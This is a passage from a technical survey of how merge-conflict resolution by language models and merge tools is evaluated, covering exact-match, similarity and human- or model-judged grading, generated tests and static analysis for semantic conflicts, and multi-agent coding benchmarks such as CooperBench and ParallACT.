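Lindenbauer, Bogomolov and Zharov (2025), in *GitGoodBench*, require an exact match. Their agent works on merges from open-source Python, Java and Kotlin projects. It can view each conflict, whole files and the overall difference between the two versions, and it resolves the conflicts one at a time. A merge counts as solved only if the agent reproduces the developer's resolution of every conflict. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 8 of 60:

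| Conflicts in the merge | Merges | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 31 | 7 |
| Several in one file | 13 | 1 |
| Several across files | 16 | 0 |

Lindenbauer and colleagues think the model struggles to make consistent choices across conflicts, though they add that the strict grading may explain part of the decline. The grading could explain the whole decline. If the model has a 7 in 31 chance of matching any one resolution, it will match two in a row about 5% of the time and three about 1% of the time. These rates are roughly consistent with its one success in the 29 harder merges.

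The benchmark also has tasks in which the agent tidies up a project's history. For these, Lindenbauer and colleagues have a language model judge the result, because there is no single best history. Many merges also have more than one good resolution.

Exact matching was also the usual standard for the first neural networks trained to resolve conflicts. MergeBERT chooses among nine patterns, such as keeping the left side or placing both sides one after the other. According to *Program Merge Conflict Resolution via Neural Transformers* (2021), it found the right resolution for 63% to 68% of conflicts. MergeGen, a later system that did slightly better, writes the resolution piece by piece and can therefore produce new code.

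The MergeBERT paper also describes a study in which 25 developers reviewed the model's suggestions for 122 conflicts from their own projects. Their answers suggest that developers would accept more of the suggestions than the exact-match rate implies.

### Merge-Bench and the cost of guessing

Merge-Bench, by Schesch and Ernst, ignores comments and spacing when comparing a model's merge with the developer's. It contains 7,938 conflict hunks in 11 programming languages from 1,439 projects. Each prompt includes one hunk with up to 20 lines of code on either side, and tells the model to return the conflict unchanged if it is unsure or the intent is ambiguous.

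These are the results for five of the models on 806 Java hunks. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Same text | Same code | Different code | Conflict left in place | Same code minus 2 × different code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.7% | 62.5% | 34.1% | 3.4% | −5.7 |
| LLMergeJ | 48.8% | 58.9% | 35.5% | 5.6% | −12.1 |
| o3 Pro | 46.1% | 54.3% | 35.1% | 10.6% | −15.9 |
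| Claude Opus 4 | 44.4% | 51.2% | 27.6% | 21.2% | −4.0 |
| Grok 4 | 33.4% | 39.7% | 17.9% | 42.4% | +3.9 |

Ignoring comments and spacing raises the match rate by 6 to 10 percentage points. A merge that drops a copyright notice, as JDime did, then still counts as a match.

The four commercial models date from 2025, and their makers have since released several newer generations. The newest models with published scores of this kind appear to be GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which another study tested on a much smaller set of conflicts (see below).

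Schesch and Ernst trained LLMergeJ themselves, starting from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that matched the developer on only 13.4% of the Java hunks. They used reinforcement learning on 3,424 other Java hunks. The model proposes several resolutions for each hunk and learns to favour the ones that earn more reward. It earns 1 for the developer's exact text, 0.5 for the same code, 0.1 for leaving the conflict in place and nothing for any other resolution. (It also earns points for showing its reasoning and using the right format.)

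These rewards encourage guessing. Leaving the conflict in place always earns 0.1, so attempting a resolution has a higher expected reward if the model has more than a 10% chance of producing the exact text. For a developer, even at k = 2, an attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Schesch and Ernst point out that a higher reward for leaving conflicts in place would make the model more cautious.

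They also claim that if a bad resolution does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, every model does more harm than good. The Java results contradict this for Grok 4, which did more good than harm by this measure because it left so many conflicts unresolved. The claim does hold for all six models they tested across languages. In that test, Grok 4 matched the developer on 31.7% of hunks and wrote different code for 20.9%, for a net score of −10.1 (31.7 − 2 × 20.9).

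But the calculation counts all code that differs from the developer's as wrong, although Schesch and Ernst call the match rate a lower bound on correctness. If just 6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's differing resolutions in Java were acceptable, its benefit would equal its harm. The break-even share is 5% for Claude Opus 4 and 11% for LLMergeJ. Across all languages, it is 25% for Gemini, so the claim is better supported there.

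The scores may also be too high for merging in general. Schesch and Ernst dropped every hunk in which any version was longer than 20 lines. They also dropped hunks whose resolution was longer than base, left and right combined, because such a resolution probably contained new code. The developers' resolutions, unlike the conflicts, appear in the projects' files, and commercial models have almost certainly trained on them. A model that has memorized the finished file can match the resolution without working from either side's change.

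### Similarity scores

A more lenient approach is to accept anything close enough to the developer's text. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *CONGRA*, collected 44,948 conflicts from 34 large projects in C, C++, Java and Python. They compare each resolution with the developer's in three ways:

- edit similarity, as in the table at the start of this section;
- winnowing, which compares fingerprints of short passages and is also used to detect copied code;
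- cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of what the two texts mean.

A resolution counts as correct if any one of the three scores is above 80%. By this standard, Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, resolved 83% of the Java conflicts, a higher rate than any model achieved on Merge-Bench. Its average scores on the three measures were only 75%, 42% and 67%. The merge that returns the old delivery fee would pass, since its edit similarity is 97%.

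Two years later, some of the same researchers tested how well a similarity score predicts whether a resolution behaves like the developer's. In *Rover*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that finds the code a conflict depends on and gives it to a language model. They took 100 of the tool's resolutions from each of three similarity bands, using the best of ten attempts at each conflict. They put each resolution back into its file, ran a syntax checker, and then judged by hand whether the file behaved the same as the developer's version.

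| Similarity to the developer's version | Valid syntax | Acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 66% or more | 85 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| 33% to 66% | 95 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
| Below 33% | 87 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

The syntax errors arose when a statement began inside the conflict and continued after it. The model wrote the whole statement, so the file contained its ending twice.

The researchers conclude that similarity and acceptability are strongly correlated. The scores are therefore useful for comparing tools over many conflicts, but poor for grading a single merge. In this sample, a cut-off at 66% would accept 100 resolutions, of which 22 are wrong, and reject 200, of which 61 are fine. ConGra's cut-off is higher, but only one of its three scores has to reach it.

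### Human labels

A person can see that `int fee = 6; return fee;` does the same thing as the developer's code. Shen and Meng (2024) relied on this kind of judgement in *ConflictBench*. They chose one conflict from each of 180 Java projects. When both sides had edited the same file, they limited the conflict to at most 20 lines of unique text on each side. They ran five merge tools on the conflicts and checked by hand whether each resolution was semantically equivalent to the developer's.

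Shen and Meng use "resolution desirability" for the share of a tool's resolutions that are equivalent to the developer's. The line-based tool KDiff3 scored 83% but resolved only 35 conflicts. JDime scored 68% with 69 resolved, and FSTMerge scored 44% with 75 resolved. The labels record only agreement with the developer, so a good merge that behaves differently from the developer's counts as undesirable.

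Their division into 136 "true" and 44 "false" conflicts is also easy to misread, because it depends mainly on whether the two sides edited the same lines. In one of their examples, the left side removes a parameter from a method and the right side renames the method. They count this as a true conflict because both edits are on one line, though a person could easily combine them.

Towqir, Zang and colleagues also graded by hand in *How Effectively Do Large Language Models Help with Build Conflict Resolution?* They used 83 build conflicts from 55 Java merges in which the left and right versions and the developer's resolution all compiled but Git's merge did not. Three of the researchers separately judged whether each suggested fix had the same effect as the developer's, then settled their disagreements. They didn't compile the fixes or run any tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved 59 of the 83 conflicts,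 Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 54, o4-mini 51 and Llama 4 Maverick 21. These models also date from 2025.

One of the conflicts shows how this comparison can catch a problem that a successful build misses. In fastjson, a Java library, the left version removed the import of an outside class called Introspector and replaced the calls to it with calls to a method of its own. The right version added a new call to Introspector. The developers changed that new call to use the left version's method. Restoring the import would also have made the program compile, but it would have brought back the dependency that the left version had just removed.

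o4-mini resolved 40 conflicts when the prompt contained only the clashing edits, 24 when it contained the complete changes on both sides, and 51 when it contained the clashing edits and the complete changes together. With the complete changes alone, the model often failed to find the conflict. Zhang and colleagues had mixed results when they replaced the 20 neighbouring lines with related code that Rover selected from elsewhere in the program. Average edit similarity rose from 60% to 68% for Qwen3-30B but fell from 74% to 65% for Llama 3.1 8B. A low score may therefore reflect the information in the prompt as much as the model's skill at merging.

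### A language model as judge

People can't label every output of every new model. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (Shen, 2026) therefore uses a language model as the judge, and first tests it on ConflictBench's human labels. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, comes from a different company than the models it grades, because a model may favour output from its own family. It reads the conflict, the proposed resolution and the developer's resolution, then decides whether the proposal is an acceptable match in meaning.

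Shen compared its verdicts with the human labels on 292 outputs of merge tools:

| Human label | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the developer | 117 | 64 |
| Does not match | 0 | 111 |

The judge accepted none of the bad resolutions and only 64.6% of the good ones. Shen concludes that its acceptances can be trusted and that the resulting scores are lower bounds.

The test had no errors in 111 cases, but the true rate of false acceptances could still be as high as about 3%. The cases also aren't independent, because one of the five tools, AutoMerge, extends JDime. Shen and Meng found that AutoMerge produced exactly the same merge as JDime in all 69 conflicts that JDime resolved.

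Shen then had the judge grade two newer models on true conflicts from ConflictBench. Each model worked in a loop that checked its output for leftover conflict markers, invalid syntax and duplicate declarations, and let it retry up to four times. The models could not leave a conflict for a person to resolve. The table compares them with the five tools on the same 49 conflicts.

| Model or tool | Resolutions graded | Accepted | Share of graded | Share of all 49 |
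| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47 | 29 | 62% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 | 27 | 55% | 55% |
| AutoMerge | 38 | 18 | 47% | 37% |
| JDime | 31 | 17 | 55% | 35% |
| IntelliMerge | 27 | 13 | 48% | 27% |
| FSTMerge | 21 | 6 | 29% | 12% |
| KDiff3 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 4% |

When JDime did resolve a conflict, it matched the developer as often as GPT-5.4 did. As Shen points out, the models' advantage comes mostly from answering more often. The last column treats an unresolved conflict as no better than a wrong resolution, which is equivalent to setting k = 1. If every rejected resolution were wrong, the effort score at k = 2 would be 0.10 for GPT-5.4 and 0.06 for JDime.

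But many of the rejected resolutions may be fine. If the judge wrongly rejects the same share of good resolutions from models as it did from tools, GPT-5.4's 27 acceptances correspond to about 42 good resolutions out of 49, or 85%. There's no direct evidence for that assumption, because nobody labelled the models' outputs by hand.

Some evidence suggests that the judge behaves differently on models' outputs. Across all the conflicts in the study, five of the models' resolutions still failed the structural checks after the last retry. Three did not parse and two contained duplicate declarations. The judge accepted four of the five, perhaps because it is given the conflict but not the whole file, so it can't detect that a declaration already exists elsewhere. Rejecting these four would lower the two models' combined rate on true conflicts by only three or four percentage points. But they are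 false acceptances of the kind that the test on tool outputs seemed to rule out, so a judge like this also needs checking against human labels of models' outputs. Shen recommends leaving structural errors to an ordinary program, which detects them reliably.

### When the developer keeps only one side

All of these methods treat the developer's choice as the right answer, and developers often discard one side's work. In ConflictBench, developers kept only the left side's edits in 61 of the 136 true conflicts and only the right side's in 36. They kept all the edits from both sides in 29, and in 14 of those they also added something new.

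A program that always returned the left version would therefore match the developer in about 45% of these conflicts, not far below GPT-5.4's 55%, although Shen's 49 conflicts are only part of the benchmark and may have a different mix. Larger samples show a similar pattern. *LLM-based vs. Search-based Merge Conflict Resolution* (Campos Junior and Murta, 2026) cites the finding by Ghiotto and colleagues that 87% of resolutions contain only lines from the two sides. Only 9% involve a more complicated selection of those lines, which leaves 78% in which the developer kept one side whole or put one after the other. A match rate is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of such simple rules for comparison.

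Grading against the developer's resolution also penalises merges that keep both sides. Of the 22 JDime resolutions that didn't match the developer's, 17 included all the edits from both sides, while the developers had mostly kept one. Shen describes a similar case from mybatis-3, a Java database library. The developer kept the right-hand version, while both language models reasonably combined the two sides. Both models' merges counted as misses, but the rule "always keep right" counted as a match.

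In a build conflict from Redisson, a Java client for the Redis database, the right branch added a required parameter to a constructor and updated the existing calls. The left branch added a second constructor that called the first without the new parameter. When Towqir and colleagues showed o4-mini one of the updated calls as an example, it suggested updating the left branch's new call in the same way. That fix would have kept both branches' changes, but the developers had resolved the conflict by deleting the left branch's constructor, so the suggestion counted as incorrect.

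o4-mini failed on 17 of the 83 build conflicts with every prompt, and 12 of these needed a fix that went against usual practice, with little or no hint of it in the program. The developers may have had a good reason that the code doesn't show, but a person who had only the code would probably fail on these 12 too. These conflicts test whether a model can guess the developers' decision, which is a different skill from keeping two behaviours intact.

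A match is good evidence that a merge is acceptable, because the merge does what the project's own programmers chose to commit. An agent would also find it hard to fake a match by deleting tests or exploiting gaps in them. But a match shows that the merge preserved both sides' behaviour only if the developer's resolution did, and a merge that doesn't match may be wrong, equally good or better. Developers also add code of their own, which is one reason more than a quarter of the resolutions Mori and Hashimoto examined failed their four conditions.

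A more basic problem with the comparison is that the developer's merge may itself contain the semantic conflict. Apart from the build-conflict study, all of these datasets consist of conflicts that Git reported. In the price cache example, there is no hunk to resolve, so the developer would probably commit Git's merge with the bug in it. If a benchmark included that merge, an agent that reproduced the bug would match the developer exactly, and an agent that fixed it by making the bulk update clear the cache would be marked wrong.

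## Detecting interference with generated tests and program analysis

Project tests miss many semantic conflicts, and the developer's resolution may contain one. A researcher can also look for interference directly, by writing new tests and running them on all four versions of the program, or by analysing the code without running it. Paulo Borba's group at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil has built tools for both methods and tried them on largely the same merges.

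### Running one test on four versions

Da Silva, Borba and colleagues built SMAT, a tool for Java, and evaluated it in *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests*. SMAT starts after a clean merge and works as follows:

1. It looks for a method, constructor or field that both sides changed, and stops if there is none.
2. It builds base, left, right and the merged version.
3. It runs programs that generate tests automatically, once on left and once on right. These programs call the code with inputs of their own choosing and keep only tests that pass on the version they started from.
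4. It runs each test three times on each of the four versions. It discards tests whose results vary between runs, and tests that don't compile on one of the versions or stop with an unexpected error.
5. It compares the four results.

The generators have no information about what the code should do, so a test generated from right only records something that right does. SMAT treats the test as a partial specification of right's change. If the test fails on base, the behaviour it records is new in right. If it also fails on the merged version, the merge has lost that behaviour.

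Four results of pass or fail make 16 possible patterns. If the test checks a single value and the program is deterministic, eight of them violate the input-output condition:

| Base | Left | Right | Merged | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fail | pass | fail | fail | the merge lost left's new behaviour |
| fail | fail | pass | fail | the merge lost right's new behaviour |
| fail | pass | pass | fail | both sides added the same behaviour and the merge lost it |
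| pass | fail | pass | pass | left removed a behaviour and the merge brought it back |
| pass | pass | fail | pass | right removed a behaviour and the merge brought it back |
| pass | fail | fail | pass | both sides removed a behaviour and the merge brought it back |
| pass | pass | pass | fail | the merge lost a behaviour that neither side had changed |
| fail | fail | fail | pass | the merged version does something that no other version does |

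The other eight patterns are consistent with a correct merge but don't prove one, because a test fails on any value except the one it expects. Suppose base and right return 0, left returns 1 and the merged version returns 2. A test that expects 0 fails on both left and the merged version, so left's change appears to have survived. A test that expects 1 reveals the problem because it passes on left but fails on the other three versions.

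Two of the rows can't occur in SMAT as the researchers ran it, because every test passed on left or right when the generator wrote it, so no test fails on both. Finding those cases would require tests generated from base or the merged version, which the researchers propose as future work.

### The price cache in the table

These are four tests that someone might write for the price-cache merge:

| Test | Base | Left | Right | Merged |
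| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read a price twice and expect one database query | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Read, change the price with the old update function, read again | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Change the price with the bulk update, then read | cannot run | cannot run | pass | pass |
| Read, change the price with the bulk update, read again | cannot run | cannot run | pass | fail |

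The first test shows that left's cache survived the merge. The last one exposes the bug, but SMAT would never generate it. Left edited the read and update functions and right added a new one, so SMAT would find no element that both sides had changed and would stop at step 1. Even if SMAT were given the test, it would discard it, because the bulk update doesn't exist in base or left and the test won't compile there.

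A more useful rule for this case is to count "cannot run" on base or left as a failure, because those versions don't offer the behaviour. The last row then becomes fail, fail, pass, fail, which means the merge lost right's new behaviour. The rule shouldn't extend to the merged version, where a test may fail to compile just because the merge correctly applied the other side's renaming.

### What the generated tests found

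The researchers tried SMAT on 85 pairs of changes from 51 merges in 31 open-source projects. They had judged by hand that 28 of the pairs interfere. SMAT found 9 of the 28 and raised 3 false alarms. In all 9, a test passed on the side it came from and failed on both the base and the merged version.

One of the nine was in HikariCP, a library that manages a program's database connections. Left made the program count a new connection only if a retry counter is 0. Right started that counter at a number from the settings instead of 0. The merged version therefore never adds to the connection count but still subtracts from it after each failure. A generated test expected a total of 10, which right returns. Base returns 12, and the merged version returns −30.

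Two of the false alarms came from flaky tests that happened to give consistent results in all three runs. The third was real interference caused by an outside library that one side had updated, but the researchers had judged only the method that both sides changed.

Another kind of false alarm is possible, though it didn't occur in the sample. Suppose left changes one variable from 0 to 1 and right does the same to an unrelated variable. A test generated from left may check that left's variable is 1 and that the other is still 0. This test passes on left but fails on base and on a correct merged version. The table of patterns therefore requires a test that checks a single value.

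The 19 misses had several causes:

- Some tests never reached the code in question. A generator might pass an empty value where the method needs a complex object, so that the method stops with an error on its first lines.
- Some code runs only with an outside resource, such as an open database session, which the generators don't set up.
- Some tests ran the interfering code but didn't check its effect. In a merge from Spring Boot, a framework for Java applications, both sides wrote to the same log, and the only check on the log was that it existed.
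- Some checks looked in the wrong place. In jsoup, which processes web pages, the interference changed an object passed into the method, while the test checked only whether the method raised an error.

In 13 of the 19 cases, the researchers could change existing tests to reveal the conflict. They thought the other 6 would need radical changes to SMAT.

Before generating tests, SMAT can also make private parts of the code public and add simple constructors that make objects easier to create. These changes led to three more detections, but they also let a test put the program into a state it never reaches in normal use. The test may then reveal a difference that no user could encounter.

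### A language model as the test writer

A language model that reads the code might produce better inputs and checks than a program that searches partly at random. In *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM*, Barbosa, Borba and Da Silva (2025) added Code Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, to SMAT to generate tests. They ran it on 79 of the 85 cases. The prompts contained the method that both sides had changed and, in some variants, a summary of each side's changes. The researchers also varied the randomness of the output and whether the prompt included an example test.

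Across all settings, the model's tests found 5 of 29 conflicts and raised no false alarms. (The earlier study had counted 28 conflicts in the full set of 85.) The best single setting found 3. Generating the tests for all the settings took about 133 hours, while Differential EvoSuite, the most successful of the older generators, found 6 conflicts in under two hours.

Only 5% to 12% of Code Llama's tests compiled, depending on the setting, so most never ran. The rate was three to eight times higher on two simpler demonstration programs. These rates are probably a poor guide to current models, because Code Llama is several generations old and Barbosa and colleagues asked for one answer per prompt, without giving the model a chance to correct compiler errors. Coding agents now routinely compile and repair their own tests.

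One of the five conflicts was new, and it shows a problem that better code generation won't solve. In CloudSlang, a tool for automating IT operations, left and right had each added different entries to a list of event types, which then had 23 entries in left and 21 in right. The older generators had missed a conflict over a list in this project because their test checked only that the list existed. Code Llama's test checked for 23 entries, so it passed on left and failed on the merged version.

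But a merged list that keeps both sides' entries must have more than 23. The test therefore rejects the merge that both programmers would presumably want. The changes do interfere, since the base, left and right versions return lists of three different lengths, but this is probably not a semantic conflict.

### Looking for connections between the edits

Santos de Jesus and colleagues detect interference without running the program. Their tool marks the lines of the merged version that each side added or changed, then looks for four kinds of connection between them:

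- Data flow: code from one side uses a value that code from the other side sets. For example, left reduces double spaces in a text to single ones, and right then removes repeated words from the same text.
- Control flow: a condition from one side decides whether code from the other side runs, as in the example with the weasel words.
- Overwriting: both sides store something in the same place. Left saves the number of double spaces in a field called fixes, and right later saves the number of repeated words there, which erases left's number.
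- Joint effect: values from both sides reach a third place that neither side changed. Left calculates the number of double spaces, right calculates the number of repeated words, and an old line returns their sum.

The tool raises an alarm if it finds any of these. It follows method calls up to five levels deep and ignores code in outside libraries. The four analyses together took a median of 18 seconds per case, while SMAT gives each of its generators five minutes.

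Santos de Jesus and colleagues tested it on 99 cases in which both sides had changed the same method or constructor. They judged that 33 had interference. The tool found 20 of these and raised 26 false alarms, giving a *precision* (the share of alarms that are correct) of 0.43 and a *recall* (the share of interfering cases found) of 0.60.

They also compared it with generated tests on 75 cases that both methods could handle. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is low if either is low. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

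| Method | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static analysis | 17 | 11 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Generated tests | 4 | 24 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tests, which had a recall of 0.32 on their own full dataset. The 75 cases exclude ten cases from that dataset, including four that involve changes to fields, which SMAT can examine but this static analysis can't. The precision of the static analysis also varies a lot with the sample. It was 0.65 on 31 cases from the earlier study of information flow and 0.16 on 30 cases from the SafeMerge study, only five of which had interference. None of these rates is a safe estimate for merges in general.

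Refactoring caused 14 of the 26 false alarms, as in the earlier example where left moves a tax calculation into its own function. Deletions were an important cause of misses, because this tool also examines only the merged version. For instance, it couldn't find the crash caused by removing the two memory checks.

### How common such connections are

The older information-flow study shows why connections between edits are weak evidence of interference. Barros Filho and Borba used JOANA, a security tool that detects leaks of confidential data, to look for information flow between the two sides' edits. They found it in about 64% of 79 merges in which both sides had edited the same method, so checking for flow doesn't narrow the search much. Fewer than half of the flagged merges they checked by hand had interference.

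Some of the flows were real but did not cause interference. In one example, based on a merge in the SimianArmy project, left writes all the program's settings to a log and right reads two of them, a user name and a password. JOANA reports a flow between the two edits. That would matter for security, since the password ends up in the log, but neither side changes a value that the other uses, so they can't interfere.

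JOANA also needs a dependence graph of the whole program. It could build one for only 118 of 157 merges, even with the settings that worked most often. In a sample of 100 successful builds, half took about a minute or less, but the slowest tenth took more than an hour.

### Removing alarms caused by refactoring

RefFilter, which Lira and colleagues presented in October 2025, targets refactorings, the most common cause of false alarms in the static analysis. It runs two existing refactoring detectors on each side's changes and discards an alarm if all the lines that one side contributed to it belong to refactorings.

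On the 99 labelled cases, RefFilter reduced the false alarms from 32 to 22 but also removed one of the 15 correct alarms. Precision rose from 0.32 to 0.39, so most of the remaining alarms were false. RefFilter missed some refactorings because they spanned several commits, and others because they replaced a fixed value with one that the program looks up through several layers of code.

Lira and colleagues also collected 1,087 unlabeled merges from a wide range of Java projects. The static analysis raised an alarm for 425 of them, and RefFilter discarded 91 of these alarms. The researchers checked the 91 by hand and agreed with discarding 68. Most of the mistakes came from changes to a variable's type. In one, a programmer had replaced a class from one JSON library with a class from another, and the detector classified this as a refactoring although the two classes may behave differently. Nobody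 has checked how many of the remaining 334 alarms are real.

### The labelled cases

The datasets behind these results are among the few collections of real merges that people have examined for interference. For the 85 pairs, six researchers worked in twos and discussed their verdicts with the whole group. When they found interference, they designed a test that reveals it, and when they didn't, they wrote down why no such test was possible. Santos de Jesus and colleagues used much the same procedure for the 99 cases, most of which came from the same earlier studies.

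Santos de Jesus and colleagues count 33 interfering cases among the 99, while Lira and colleagues count 28, so their labels differ on at least five cases. All the code is public, and Barbosa and colleagues warn that a language model may have seen it in training.

A bigger limitation is that the datasets include only merges in which both sides changed the same method, constructor or field. The researchers judged only that element and the code it uses. Such merges are uncommon. Of the 64,128 merges Barros Filho and Borba examined, 1,211 (about 2%) merged cleanly although both sides had edited the same method. The test conflicts that Shen and colleagues could explain all came from edits to different elements. The datasets therefore contain nothing like the price cache, and recall on them doesn't show how well a method would find conflicts of that kind.

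### What a result proves

When a generated test shows one of the eight patterns, it provides an input on which the merged program violates the input-output condition, and anyone can rerun the test. If the test is deterministic and checks one value, the interference is certain, and the only open question is whether it matters to anyone. The lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that a merge is free of interference, since SMAT missed 19 of 28 known cases.

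An alarm from the static analysis shows only that one side's edits might affect the other's, and more than half of these alarms were false. The absence of an alarm is somewhat better evidence that a merge is free of interference than generated tests finding nothing, but the analysis still missed 13 of 33 cases. Of the techniques covered so far, only a proof like SafeMerge's can show that a merge of real Java code is free of interference on every input, and it covers only one method at a time.

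To grade a merge, a method must also distinguish a good merge from a bad one made from the same two sides. The double-space example shows how difficult this is. The input "the the  dog" has two spaces before "dog". If the merged program reduces double spaces first and then removes the repeated word, it returns "the  dog", again with two spaces, because removing the word joins the spaces on either side of it. Removing repeated words first fixes this and gives "the dog".

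The static analysis raises an alarm for both merges, since in either order one side's code uses the text that the other side's code has changed. Whether a generated test does better depends on what it checks:

| Check, using left's behaviour | Base | Left | Right | Spaces first | Repeated words first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The result is "the the dog" | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
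| The result has no double spaces | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass |

An automatic generator tends to produce a check like the one in the top row, because the generator records the exact result that left returned. Such a test detects the interference but also fails the repaired merge, just as the test for 23 list entries fails any merge that keeps both sides' entries. The check in the bottom row tests for what left's programmer wanted, so it fails the merge with interference and passes the repaired one. Generated tests can therefore be used for grading only after someone has confirmed that a good merge would pass them.

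The static analysis is useful only as a filter for finding cases. It is fast and finds more of the known cases than the tests do, but someone still has to examine what it finds. At RefFilter's precision of 0.39, collecting 100 merges with real interference would mean inspecting about 260 alarms and then deciding which of the 100 merges are conflicts.

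## What happens when agents' parallel changes are combined

The merges that Borba's group labelled came from project histories. Other researchers have given agents separate tasks in the same program and tested the combined result. Success can depend on three different abilities:

- avoiding a conflict while coding, for example by agreeing with the other agent on who edits what;
- noticing that two existing changes will conflict;
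- integrating two finished branches into one program that keeps the behaviour of both.

Most of the benchmarks leave the merging to Git or to a very small model, so they mainly measure how well agents avoid conflicts.

### Two features, two agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task is to add two new features to the same version of a library. The researchers designed the features to touch the same code, wrote tests for each, and checked that one program could contain both. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines. In 77% of the tasks, the researchers' own implementations of the two features conflict.

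Each agent in a pair sees only its own feature and works in a separate copy of the library. The agents can send each other messages, which appear in the recipient's next prompt. A program then tries up to three ways of merging their work: first an ordinary Git merge, then a merge that keeps both sides' text wherever they conflict, and finally a small language model trained to resolve simple conflicts. The pair succeeds if the merged version passes the tests for both features.

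For comparison, a single agent implements both features. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

The two strongest models, both from 2025, lost more than 40% of their solo successes when they worked in pairs. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues add two results that rule out simple explanations for this drop. Pairs of the best models failed about half the time even on tasks where each agent could implement its own feature alone. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten.

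Messages helped little. For GPT-5, they raised the share of tasks that passed after an ordinary Git merge from 14% to 20%. But when the program could also keep both sides' text, the share was 27% with or without messages. A trivial rule could have resolved most of the conflicts that the messages prevented.

In one failure from Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates, two agents each had to add an option to the same grouping function. Left's option controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same value, and right's reverses the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same list of parameters, so the agents exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit which lines. To avoid a textual conflict, right's agent added both options and reported that "CA" and "ca" would count as different by default. Left's feature needed them to count as the same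 by default. Left's agent had said so earlier, but neither agent noticed the contradiction, and the merged version failed.

In a small experiment on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some decline is expected, because each extra agent presumably brings another feature that has to work. If each feature worked independently 83% of the time, the success rate would be 69% with two agents, 57% with three and 47% with four. The actual rates for three and four agents were lower, which suggests that coordination also got harder.

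### Newer scores on CooperBench

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best newer result. When problems recur, agents in its system propose working rules, such as having another agent review every interface change before merging. The software that runs the agents enforces the rules they adopt. Pairs of agents using Relic solved 371 of 469 tasks (79%), compared with 277 (59%) for the best previously released system in which the agents work as equals.

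These scores are not comparable with the original 28%, because Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If all 183 counted as failures, Relic's score would be 57%. If those tasks really are broken, the original scores are probably too low for both single agents and pairs.

A comparison on 47 tasks is easier to interpret because every system used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. A single agent solved 26 of them, an ordinary pair 13 and a Relic pair 28. The ordinary pair still solved only half as many as the single agent, even with a newer model, but Relic closed the gap. (The difference between 26 and 28 is too small to show that a Relic pair beats a single agent.)

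### Agents that don't know about each other

In CooperBench, the agents know they have a partner. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, study what happens when two developers give their agents separate requests and neither agent knows about the other. Their benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 tasks from 11 open-source projects. Each task pairs a requirement from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing collection of coding tasks, with a new one. The researchers wrote 27 of the new requirements, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the other 128, which the researchers reviewed.

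In the 85 *contradictory* tasks, both requirements change the same code in ways that don't combine mechanically. Despite the name, one program can satisfy both. For example, Ansible, a tool for managing servers, has a function that checks whether a text is a valid variable name. Left's requirement is stricter rules, such as rejecting non-English letters. Right's is an option to accept names with dots, such as foo.bar, if each part is valid. Left's agent rewrote the body of the function, while right's agent added the option to the old body. Each version passed its own tests, but Git reported a conflict. The correct merge keeps right's option and applies left's rules to each part of the name.

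In the 70 *complementary* tasks, the two changes depend on each other. In Vuls, a security scanner, the left change must make the program recognise a type of network switch, and the right change must make it choose software labels based on the hardware it recognises. The scanner needs both changes to label these switches correctly.

The researchers ran a series of checks to make sure that the tasks have these properties. Every contradictory task passes five:

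1. The base fails both sides' tests.
2. Each side's reference solution passes that side's tests.
3. Applying both reference solutions one after the other fails the combined tests.
4. Merging them with Git also fails the combined tests.
5. A separately written joint solution passes the combined tests.

A complementary task passes two checks. Either reference solution alone fails a test of the combined behaviour, and the two together pass it.

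The fifth check excludes impossible tasks, such as a program that must return both 110 and 95. The third and fourth select tasks on which simple merging fails, so parallel agents' low scores are partly due to how the tasks were selected. As Mediratta and colleagues say, the results don't show how often such conflicts occur in practice.

Claude Opus 4.8 ran on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. Three open-weight models, each in two agent programs, ran on all 155 tasks. The columns for these models show the average of the six model-program combinations.

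| Setting | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| The same, with access to the tests | 98% | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Two agents, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
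| Two agents, messages through a shared file | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Two agents, set times to exchange messages | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
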